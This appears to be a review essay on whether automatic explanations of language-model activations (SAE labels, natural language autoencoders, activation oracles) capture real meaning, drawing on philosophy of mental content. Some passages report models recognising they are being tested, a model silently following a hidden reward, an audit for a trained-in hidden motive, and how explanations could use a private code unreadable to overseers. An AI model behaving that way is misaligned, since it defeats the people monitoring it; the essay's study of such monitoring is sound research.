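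The same few elements are active, and only their directions change, from D to WD, so an SAE can look for the new directions. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in small experiments a random two-layer network with such a step seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

If the reply is right, a label such as "the word 'papers'" may correctly describe what a feature in a random network responds to and deserve its high score. But the score then can't show that the network learned a concept. Heap and colleagues similarly conclude only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs have found learned computation. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they tested only one family of models and one explainer.

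### The same meaning in two alphabets

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian text to test whether features keep responding to a meaning when its written form changes. Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts text from one to the other without loss, so a sentence can look very different while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

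The test used 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, covering news, instructional and travel writing. Karne had each sentence, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated sentence of similar length in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, making 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian unchanged, and corrected the rest, usually by changing a few words.

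Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token. Each of the model's 62 layers had its own SAE with 16,384 features. In layer 31, a text activated about 22 of them on average.

The Jaccard index measures how far two sets of active features overlap. For sets A and B,

J(A, B) = number of features in both sets / number of features in at least one

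If two texts activate 22 features each and share 12, they activate 32 different features in total, so J = 12/32, or about 0.38. J ranges from 0 for sets with no features in common to 1 for identical sets.

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase differ in language, script and wording. Their average index across the layers was 0.39, with a peak of 0.57, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Changing only the Serbian script gave 0.73, rewording an English sentence gave 0.63, and changing between Serbian and Russian gave 0.50. Many features therefore respond to something that translation preserves. Karne found the same ordering in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family with differently trained SAEs.

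To study individual features, Karne collected pairs of a feature and a sentence in which the feature was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Neuronpedia supplied the labels, which Claude Sonnet had written, and a classifier kept only the features whose labels named a topic or meaning. The miss rate for another version of the sentence is then

miss rate = pairs in which the feature is inactive on that version / all pairs

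In layer 53, for example, there were 1,392 pairs. The feature was inactive on the English paraphrase in about 100 of them, and on the Serbian version in about 420, averaged over the two scripts. Neuronpedia had labels for four layers:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
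| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The main result is that features missed Serbian up to four times as often as reworded English. The fourfold ratio comes from layer 53, where the miss rates were 30.1% for Serbian and 7.3% for reworded English. In layer 16 the ratio was 1.4. Even in Cyrillic, the features responded far more often to the right sentence than to an unrelated one, which they missed 77% to 96% of the time.

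The comparison with English is also somewhat unfair to Serbian. Karne selected features because they were active on the English and Russian versions, which gave reworded English sentences an advantage. Karne therefore treats the measured gap between languages as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem because Karne used neither script to select features. The miss rates for the two scripts are indistinguishable in layer 16, but in layer 53 the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin rate (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

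That difference can't come from meaning, because the sentences mean the same thing. Karne suggests that the model saw some forms more often in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in recent web crawls, Russian of 6–7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Serbian appears more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order, but an experiment that varied the training data would be better evidence.

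### What the Serbian misses say about labels

Karne used labels only to choose which features to include, not to calculate the miss rate, and the ratios between the scripts were much the same without that filter. The main finding is therefore about features, which respond unevenly to different forms of the same sentence. It is also about labels if the sentence contains the concept that the label names.

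Karne checked this by hand for 60 misses. The labels described the feature's top excerpts at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was clearly present in only 25 of the 60 missed sentences, partly present in 10, and absent from the other 25. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but inactive on the Cyrillic one. Judged by its label, the feature should have been inactive on all three.

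A large share of the misses thus point to labels that are inaccurate in English too. The share is uncertain because one person made all the judgments and knew which layer and script each case came from. Even so, the headline result should be read as a mix of two kinds of miss. Some features have accurate labels but don't respond in Serbian, while others have labels that never described them well.

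When a feature is inactive on text that contains the labelled concept, it is again unclear what the feature represents. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but inactive on the Cyrillic one. This is an error if the feature represents Olympic athletes, but not if it represents something narrower, tied to the forms of writing that the model handles best. The miss rate is the same in either case. A more general feature may also have responded instead, but Karne didn't examine which other features were active.

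Karne also collected labels from a second explainer, Gemini Flash Lite, and some differed in meaning from Claude's. For one feature, Claude wrote "mice" and Gemini wrote "animals in studies". Both labels fit Karne's example sentence about diabetic mice, but only Gemini's also covers laboratory rats. For another feature, Claude wrote "historical events" and Gemini wrote "negative historical events". In layer 53, the classifier rejected 45% of Claude's labels and 30% of Gemini's as not purely about content. The choice of explainer can therefore affect whether a feature seems to be about a topic.

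The miss rates changed much less. With Gemini's labels, their ratio between the scripts in layer 53 was 1.36 instead of 1.35. Karne concludes that the failure lies in the features and not in either labeller. The near-identical ratios support this for the gap between scripts, but they don't show which of two competing labels is right.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs. They succeeded in the basic cases. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it and prompted the model with "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about coffee instead of cocktails.

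Another feature, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", and so also to "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The original model wrote about a coffin, while the altered one used words like "casket". The feature's effect on the output matches its activations rather than its label. A feature labelled as about Morocco similarly responded to "morsel" and "morals".

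The explainer probably inferred coffee from excerpts in which "coff" usually began the word "coffee". For those excerpts, "references to coffee" and "the letters 'coff'" are equally good labels. A scorer would need a text about coffins, or one about espresso that never uses the word "coffee", to tell the two labels apart.

Labels can also fail to distinguish features from one another. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee with slightly different emphases, such as café culture or drinks including wine. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly every feature responded to each list. If the differences between the labels were informative, each list should have activated its own feature most. After the researchers adjusted for the features' different scales, that happened for only two of the five lists. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine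 and coffee" didn't respond to "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison". Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently.

One feature was labelled as being about climate change but was active on more than 96% of tokens. No topic occurs that often, so the label can at most describe what makes the feature respond unusually strongly.

Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as examples, so they can't show how common such failures are. The labels came from OpenAI's o4-mini and the SAEs from a different research group, so the results don't directly test Anthropic's own features. The examples show that a label can name a recognisable concept, and come with an apparently convincing set of excerpts, even though the feature is responding to a string of letters.

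### Several explanations for one computation

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon that appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for matches that would arise by chance.

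Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations better than chance. A statistical correction was enough to fix the salmon result, but they argue that the problem in interpretability has a deeper cause, because the data often can't single out one explanation even in principle.

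The statistical term for this is non-identifiability. Let θ stand for an explanation and P(θ) for the pattern of observations it predicts. Explanations are identifiable if different ones always predict different observations:

if θ ≠ θ′, then P(θ) ≠ P(θ′)

If two explanations predict the same observations, collecting more of those observations can't decide between them. Méloux and colleagues think this happens in two ways. Several accounts may fit the same inputs and outputs, or a network may contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. In the second case, finding one pathway doesn't rule out the others.

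Two automatic labels are tied when they provide no basis for predicting different activations. In a mild case, "references to coffee" and "the letters 'coff'" are tied on a limited set of excerpts, but one text about coffins separates them. The tie between "horses" and "text about horses" is more serious. These labels suggest different contents, since one is about animals and the other about writing. But every excerpt the scorer receives is a text, so the labels provide no basis for different predictions on any excerpt, and more excerpts and a better explainer wouldn't break the tie.

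Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing results from a trained network with those from the same network with random weights. When they applied such a test to classifiers trained on activations, it removed some of the false discoveries. They consider it a very weak test, because other explanations may fit as well as the one that passes. More broadly, they propose treating explanations as models that are useful for prediction and control, and reporting how uncertain those explanations are. A researcher who took this approach could accept both labels for the horse feature, since they predict the same activations, but could no longer claim that the score had shown what the feature represents.

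### Models that explain their own features

A model that labels its own features could repeat its misunderstandings, but it might also have information that an outside model lacks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models to describe features, using existing interpretability techniques to supply the correct answers. A model generally described its own features better than another model did, even when the other model was more capable.

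If labels depended only on reading excerpts well, the more capable model should have had the advantage, so the result suggests that a label can draw on the network's internal states as well as on general knowledge of English. But the training answers came from the same kind of methods whose errors are in question. A model that learned from a mistaken label could repeat the mistake and be scored as correct, so the experiment can't show that self-explanations are free of the explainer's assumptions.

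### Inaccurate labels and circular ones

An inaccurate label can be a mistaken report about something that was already there, so it doesn't prove that labelling is circular. Ronge and colleagues could find the mistake about coffins because the feature's activations didn't depend on what o4-mini had called it. That mistake, the errors in GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL, and the 25 sentences in which Karne couldn't find the labelled concept all support treating labels as reports.

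Even if all 300 of GPT-4's labels had perfect precision and recall, a scorer would still have to understand them, so accuracy wouldn't remove the circularity either.

The results from random networks bear more directly on grounding. If a scorer's success with the label "horses" were enough to make a feature represent horses, features in an untrained network would represent things too, even though the network has learned nothing and does nothing useful with them. A defender of this view could accept that, but most people who attribute concepts to a language model think it acquired them in training, so they need a further condition, beyond a good labelling score, that an untrained network doesn't meet.

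The tie between "horses" and "text about horses" also concerns grounding, because it would remain even if every label were accurate. Something other than the match between labels and activations would have to settle whether the feature is about animals or about writing. Given the difference between the Serbian scripts, any theory that settles this must also determine, without relying on the feature's English label, whether a feature makes a mistake when it doesn't activate on a Cyrillic sentence about an athlete.

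## Explanations trained by rebuilding the activation

All the labels discussed so far depend on a scorer that can already interpret a word like "horses". In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that seems to work without one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into English and then turns the English back into an activation, and its training rewards text from which the original activation can be rebuilt accurately. No person labels the activations, and no scorer has to predict anything from the words. NLA explanations therefore seem the best candidates for avoiding the objection that automatic explanations take meaning for granted.

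### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two copies of the model under study, called the target model. One copy, the verbaliser, writes the text. It receives a fixed English prompt to describe a vector's semantic content, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It never receives the passage the target model was processing.

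The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the verbaliser's text. It stops at the layer from which the activation came, and a final learned step turns its last internal vector into a guess ĥ at the original activation h. Training tries to minimise the squared error

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors. To make this figure easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error of always guessing the mean activation h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

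FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean, (0.5, 0.5), is at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), its squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08 for each, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. A perfect reconstructor scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write texts that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

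### Describing a whole activation

A label for an SAE feature is a general claim, such as that one direction is active on texts about horses. An NLA text is about a single vector, taken from one layer at one token of one passage. It can therefore state a whole proposition, as Chalmers wanted, rather than only list the concepts involved. In one safety test of Claude Opus 4.6, an NLA text included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

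But a general claim is easier to test. The label "references to coffee" could be tested on texts nobody had tried, and a text about coffins showed that it was wrong. An NLA text can't be tested on other passages, because a different passage produces a different vector. It also doesn't reveal what any particular feature represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't determine which part of the activation led to which part of the text.

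The score also applies to the explanation as a whole. An activation can carry information about the topic, the grammar, the last word and much else, so a false sentence about one of these may barely change the reconstruction error.

### Where the English comes from

Both parts begin as copies of a model that has already learned English, but the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start". They cut passages off at random points, recorded the activation on the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage up to that point. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

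The prompt for these summaries asked Claude which features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what the model must be "thinking about" at the end of the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8, so training on Claude's summaries accounts for about half of the final FVE. In the main stage of training, a penalty limits how far the verbaliser's word probabilities move from their values after the warm start. The finished verbaliser still writes in the style of the summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings.

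These measures, rather than the objective, keep the text in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective does not require the text to be readable or semantically related to the activation. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

An NLA thus avoids human labels but still gets its English from the target model and from Claude. Of the five points at which labelling relies on meaning, scoring changes most. The reconstructor only has to return the right vector, whether or not it interprets "horses" as meaning horses. Because scoring doesn't require the words to have their English meanings, a good score can't show that the explanation is true when read as English.

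### A code that only the two parts share

A thought experiment shows how little the quality of a reconstruction can depend on whether the explanation is true. Suppose an NLA has to describe only three activations, one for each of three passages. We can compare two pairs of verbaliser and reconstructor for this task.

| Passage (invented) | First pair's text | Second pair's text |
|---|---|---|
| Two horses grazed beside the fence. | "The passage is about horses." | "The passage is about an invoice." |
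| The invoice is due on Friday. | "The passage is about an invoice." | "The passage is about a sauce." |
| Simmer the sauce for ten minutes. | "The passage is about a sauce." | "The passage is about horses." |

The second reconstructor has learned the second verbaliser's code, so it returns the horse activation when it receives the sentence about an invoice. Both pairs rebuild every activation exactly, so both have an FVE of 1, although every sentence from the second pair is false.

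The same trick works for a whole language. Let R(z) be the vector that a reconstructor returns for the text z, and let σ be any rearrangement of the possible texts. Change the verbaliser so that it writes σ(z) wherever it would have written z, and change the reconstructor so that it reverses σ first. Since

R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

every rebuilt vector stays the same, and so does the FVE. Putnam's permutation argument rearranges what words refer to and leaves each sentence's truth value alone. This rearrangement leaves the score alone and can make every true sentence false.

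Whether the coded sentences are false depends on the language in which they are read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares NLA training with Lewis's signalling games, in which a speaker sees something and sends a signal, a listener acts on it, and both gain if the act suits what the speaker saw. For Lewis, a signal's meaning is just the convention the pair settles on, so "The passage is about an invoice" is true of the horse passage in the second pair's private language. But people who use an NLA to inspect a model read its text as English, and in English the sentence is false.

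The penalty on drift makes such a code unlikely, because a verbaliser that adopted it would have to move away from what it learned in the warm start. But the penalty also keeps the verbaliser close to Claude's summaries, whether or not they are true.

### Training on false summaries

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, nearly carried out the thought experiment. They trained one NLA in the usual way on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For another, they told Claude to write summaries that were related to the passage but entirely false. For example, one passage advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, and the false summary said the art came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the finished NLAs' claims about 1,000 new passages were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

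| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs end up rebuilding activations almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Even the usual NLA's claims became less plausible while its reconstructions improved.

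Zhang and Turner offer two possible explanations. The first is that Claude almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even in its false summaries, and that word may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. In support of this, an NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which covers the end of the passage, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the falsehoods follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode, which would be much closer to the shared code. Under either explanation, a text can score well even if it is almost entirely false.

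Some of their other experiments were more reassuring. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser stopped writing it within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space in a text of limited length and, because it never changed, gave the reconstructor no information. So training removes Claude's additions if they don't help reconstruction, but it can keep a falsehood that varies with the activation.

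### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this gap into a general argument. They imagine a text with two clauses. The first identifies the activation by naming apologetic words that set it off, such as "sorry". The second claims that the model has chosen to break bad news gently, which characterises the activation by describing what it does in the model's processing.

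If the identifying clause already gives the reconstructor all it needs, deleting the other clause makes no difference to the score. Replacing it with a falsehood, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, matters only if the new words move the rebuilt vector. Their argument has three steps:

1. The score depends only on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original.
2. A text can lead to a close vector by identifying the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does.
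3. Therefore a good score doesn't show that the text is right about what the activation does.

The shared code shows that step 2 is possible in principle. The NLA trained on false summaries makes it credible in practice, but only for claims about the passage. Šekrst and Geld compare the identifying clause to Kripke's idea that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning, as the length of a stick in Paris once fixed the length of a metre. The reconstructor is more permissive because, although the stick really was a metre long, a text can lead back to an activation without being true of that activation.

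### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The best evidence that NLA texts are more than arbitrary signals comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt vectors, Δ, gave them a direction to add to the model's activation h at the line break:

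h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

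If the explanation were an arbitrary code, the edit would have led the reconstructor to an unrelated vector, and there would have been no reason to expect the new line to end in "mouse". The result therefore shows that the reconstructor connects "mouse" with a direction that makes the target model write about mice. Tests with reworded texts also suggest that the code is not arbitrary. Shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï had a separate model rewrite the texts from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and the median rewrite moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1% of the way to the vector rebuilt from another activation's text.

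Another experiment used a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA texts, and the resulting direction produced more odd answers than a random direction did. The edit didn't add the word the model went on to write, so it can't have worked just by promoting that word. The effect is fragile, though, and the researchers report that it does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

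Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits had these effects. They reply that a word like "mouse" selects a region of activation space, and that the steering, not the reconstruction score, tested what the activation does there. They also think several descriptions fit the reward result. The altered state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and any of these could respond to the edit in the same way. The ambiguity between "horses" and "text about horses" also arises here, since a plan to write the word "rabbit" would explain the first result as well as a thought about the animal would.

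### The independent checks

In each of their case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another method to confirm what the NLA suggested. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA texts referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of its SAE features agreed.

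Claims about what the model believes are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports that NLA texts showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test in 16% of transcripts from one coding evaluation, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The figure changed as expected when the researchers made test prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but "the model believes it is being tested" is only one description of that state.

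In an auditing exercise, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. But this NLA began as a copy of the model it was describing, so its verbaliser's starting weights already contained knowledge of the motive, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The exercise shows that the NLA is useful, but it remains uncertain how much of each text came from the activation and how much from the verbaliser.

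### What the false claims reveal

NLA texts often contain details that aren't in the passage. Zhang and Turner report that in the texts for Opus 4.6, claims about a passage's theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people or things and 24% for claims about other details. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of 0.61. Zhang and Turner's own NLA had a higher FVE of 0.70, although its claims were true much less often.

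Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could separate true claims from false ones. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the error grew. On average, the error grew most when they deleted a true claim, less when they deleted a false but related claim, and least when they deleted an unrelated one. The pattern was noisy, so they call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

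Šekrst and Geld think the pattern reflects closeness rather than truth, because true claims about a passage tend to be the closest to it. They also point out that the test covered only claims about the passage, not claims about what the model was doing. Both points are fair, but if true claims are usually the closest, a claim's effect on the score is still some evidence that it is true.

Denamganaï's experiment held closeness nearly constant. A separate model changed one claim in an NLA text, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and the experiment tested which version the reconstructor mapped closer to the real activation. The original was closer 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations, but the 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes chance. The original was closer in all 320 comparisons with texts written for other conversations. Changing one claim increased the angular error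 by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was far more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim.

This supports Šekrst and Geld, but Denamganaï assumed that the original NLA text was true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.6% of claims in the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported by the passage or contradicted it. Many of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards chance even if the reconstructor could tell true claims from false ones.

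Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models. As reconstruction improved, a separate model could extract more specific information about the passage from the texts, but the texts also became less reliable. The correlation between the FVE and an index of unsupported claims and writing defects ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the decline in reliability may depend on the model or the training. More than 75% of the claims in the released NLAs' texts lacked support, yet a judge model that received only the NLA text could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

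A true statement can also fail to improve the score. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A true statement that rules out up and down halves the possibilities. But left and right still average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected error as before.

All these counts compare the NLA text with the passage, although the text is supposed to describe the activation. Suppose a model processes the invented sentence about a cow in a dark paddock, and the NLA text mentions a horse. A judge would count this as a false claim, but if the model had represented the cow as a horse, the text would describe the activation correctly. To tell whether the error is in the text or in the model, a researcher needs to know what the activation represents, which is what the NLA was supposed to reveal.

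The text does seem to depend on the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs for four models on vectors made by adding and subtracting activations, as in the analogy "king minus man plus woman". The texts mostly included the target of the analogy ("queen" here) and rarely the subtracted word. No passage had produced these vectors, so the verbaliser can't simply have been recovering one.

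Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have shown that NLA texts carry information from the activation in mostly ordinary English, and that editing the words can change the model's behaviour in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld have shown that the reconstruction score doesn't establish that what a text states about the activation's role is true. The two positions are compatible, and the technical paper advises readers to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. Anthropic's announcement is less careful, because it counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, which is the inference that Šekrst and Geld reject. Šekrst and Geld worry most about explanations that describe hidden motives and deception in real models, where researchers may have no other way to confirm what the text states.

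### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether a passage's tone is positive. Researchers supply the correct answers during training, so oracles rely on existing meanings more explicitly than NLAs do. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles could still recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model and that didn't appear in the input. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle could identify the word from the target model's activations.

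A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and they think an unprompted NLA text is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that oracles gave answers too vague to be wrong and confidently made up details when researchers asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from decoding and paraphrasing nearby text, and the oracle may sometimes have answered from its own knowledge.

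Slava Chalnev independently developed a method very similar to the NLA, with a warm start, a reconstructor and a penalty on drift. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), he writes that the outputs are often plausible but very lossy, and that they are usually guesses about the surrounding context rather than good descriptions of the activation.

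## Theories of content that need no interpreter

A label, an NLA text or an oracle's answer can be wrong about what an activation represents only if there is a fact about what the activation represents. If that fact always depended on another reader's interpretation, the regress would begin again. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains the difficulty by comparing thoughts with words. The word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think of cats. Thoughts can't get their content this way, because that would require further thoughts. Some internal states must therefore have content that no interpreter gave them.

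### The disjunction problem

In the worked example with six texts, "horses, or cows at night" scored higher than "horses" because the activation of 6 on a cow counted as correct under that explanation. The feature's content could likewise be either "horse" or "horse or cow at night". We can turn any mistake into a success by adding its cause to the content, so if a state meant whatever causes it, there would be no mistakes. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous.

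In the online post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen point out that a feature can look polysemantic when it has only one meaning. A researcher who finds a feature active on horses and on some cows may conclude that it means both, when it means only "horse" and the model sometimes mistakes cows for horses.

Mistakes are not the only kind of cause that shouldn't count towards content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* tests theories against four such kinds of cause, and each has a counterpart in a neural network.

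| Cause | For a brain state that means "dog" | For a feature that means "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A fox in poor light | A cow in a dark paddock |
| Interference | A microelectrode | A researcher who sets the feature to a high value |
| Association | "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" | "What animal does a jockey ride?" |
| Intermediate step | The dog's image on the retina | The word "horse" in the text |

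A theory of content has to do more than account for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that someone who thinks of a dog on hearing the question about Fido hasn't made a mistake. But the thought is about a dog, not about the question that prompted it.

### Information and the learning period

Fred Dretske's theory of 1981 starts from information. A state carries information about a condition if the condition is more likely, or less likely, when the state occurs than it is in general. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the amount as mutual information:

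I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

Suppose the six texts are equally likely, and treat the feature as either active or inactive. Two of the six are about horses, so the uncertainty about whether a text is about horses is 0.92 bits. If the feature is inactive, no uncertainty remains. If it is active, the text is one of the two horse texts or the cow text, so the uncertainty is again 0.92 bits. The feature is active half the time, so 0.46 bits remain on average, and it carries 0.92 − 0.46 = 0.46 bits about horses. It carries 1 bit about "horses, or cows at night", because whether it is active determines whether the text fits that description.

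Information alone therefore favours the disjunction, just as the correlation score did. It also doesn't account for error. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine someone wearing prisms that flip the image entering their eyes. This person reaches left for things on the right, although their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

Dretske's solution was to add a learning period in which a teacher makes sure that only horses cause the state. This gives the state the function of responding to horses, so if something else causes it later, that is a mistake. To apply the theory to a network, a researcher would need to know which texts activated the feature during training. If no text about a cow at night did, the feature means "horse" and the 6 is a mistake.

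Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, since children use words both correctly and incorrectly for a long time. This is less of a problem for a network, whose weights stop changing when training ends. His other objection is harder to answer. If a text about a cow seen at night had appeared on the last day of training, the feature would have been active on it too, so we could equally say that the model learned to respond to anything that is either a horse or a cow seen at night. A teacher's intention to teach "horse" might rule this out, but then the state's content would depend on the content of the teacher's thoughts. Also, nobody who trains a language model has intentions about its individual features.

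Another way to exclude the cow is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, as Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they identify a feature by its strongest activations. Only horses push the invented feature's activation above 7, but the cow also pushes it above 5, and the activations don't determine which threshold to use. Fodor's reply to Stampe applies here too. Even if activations above 7 mean "horse", we still need a reason to think an activation of 6 means "horse" rather than "horse or cow at night".

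### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he first published in 1987, treats some causes as more basic than others. On this theory, a state means "horse" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. Other things cause the state only because horses do, while horses don't cause it because the other things do.
3. This dependence holds at each moment and isn't just a fact about history.

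The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating doesn't mean "food".

A researcher could test for this kind of dependence by editing the network to remove the feature's response to horses, then checking whether the text about the cow in the dark paddock still activates it. She would then restore the network, remove only the response to the cow text, and check whether horses still activate the feature. The cow text uses words that would suit a horse, so the response to it may well depend on the response to horses and not the reverse. If so, the feature means "horse". The response to the question about jockeys should depend on the response to horses in the same way.

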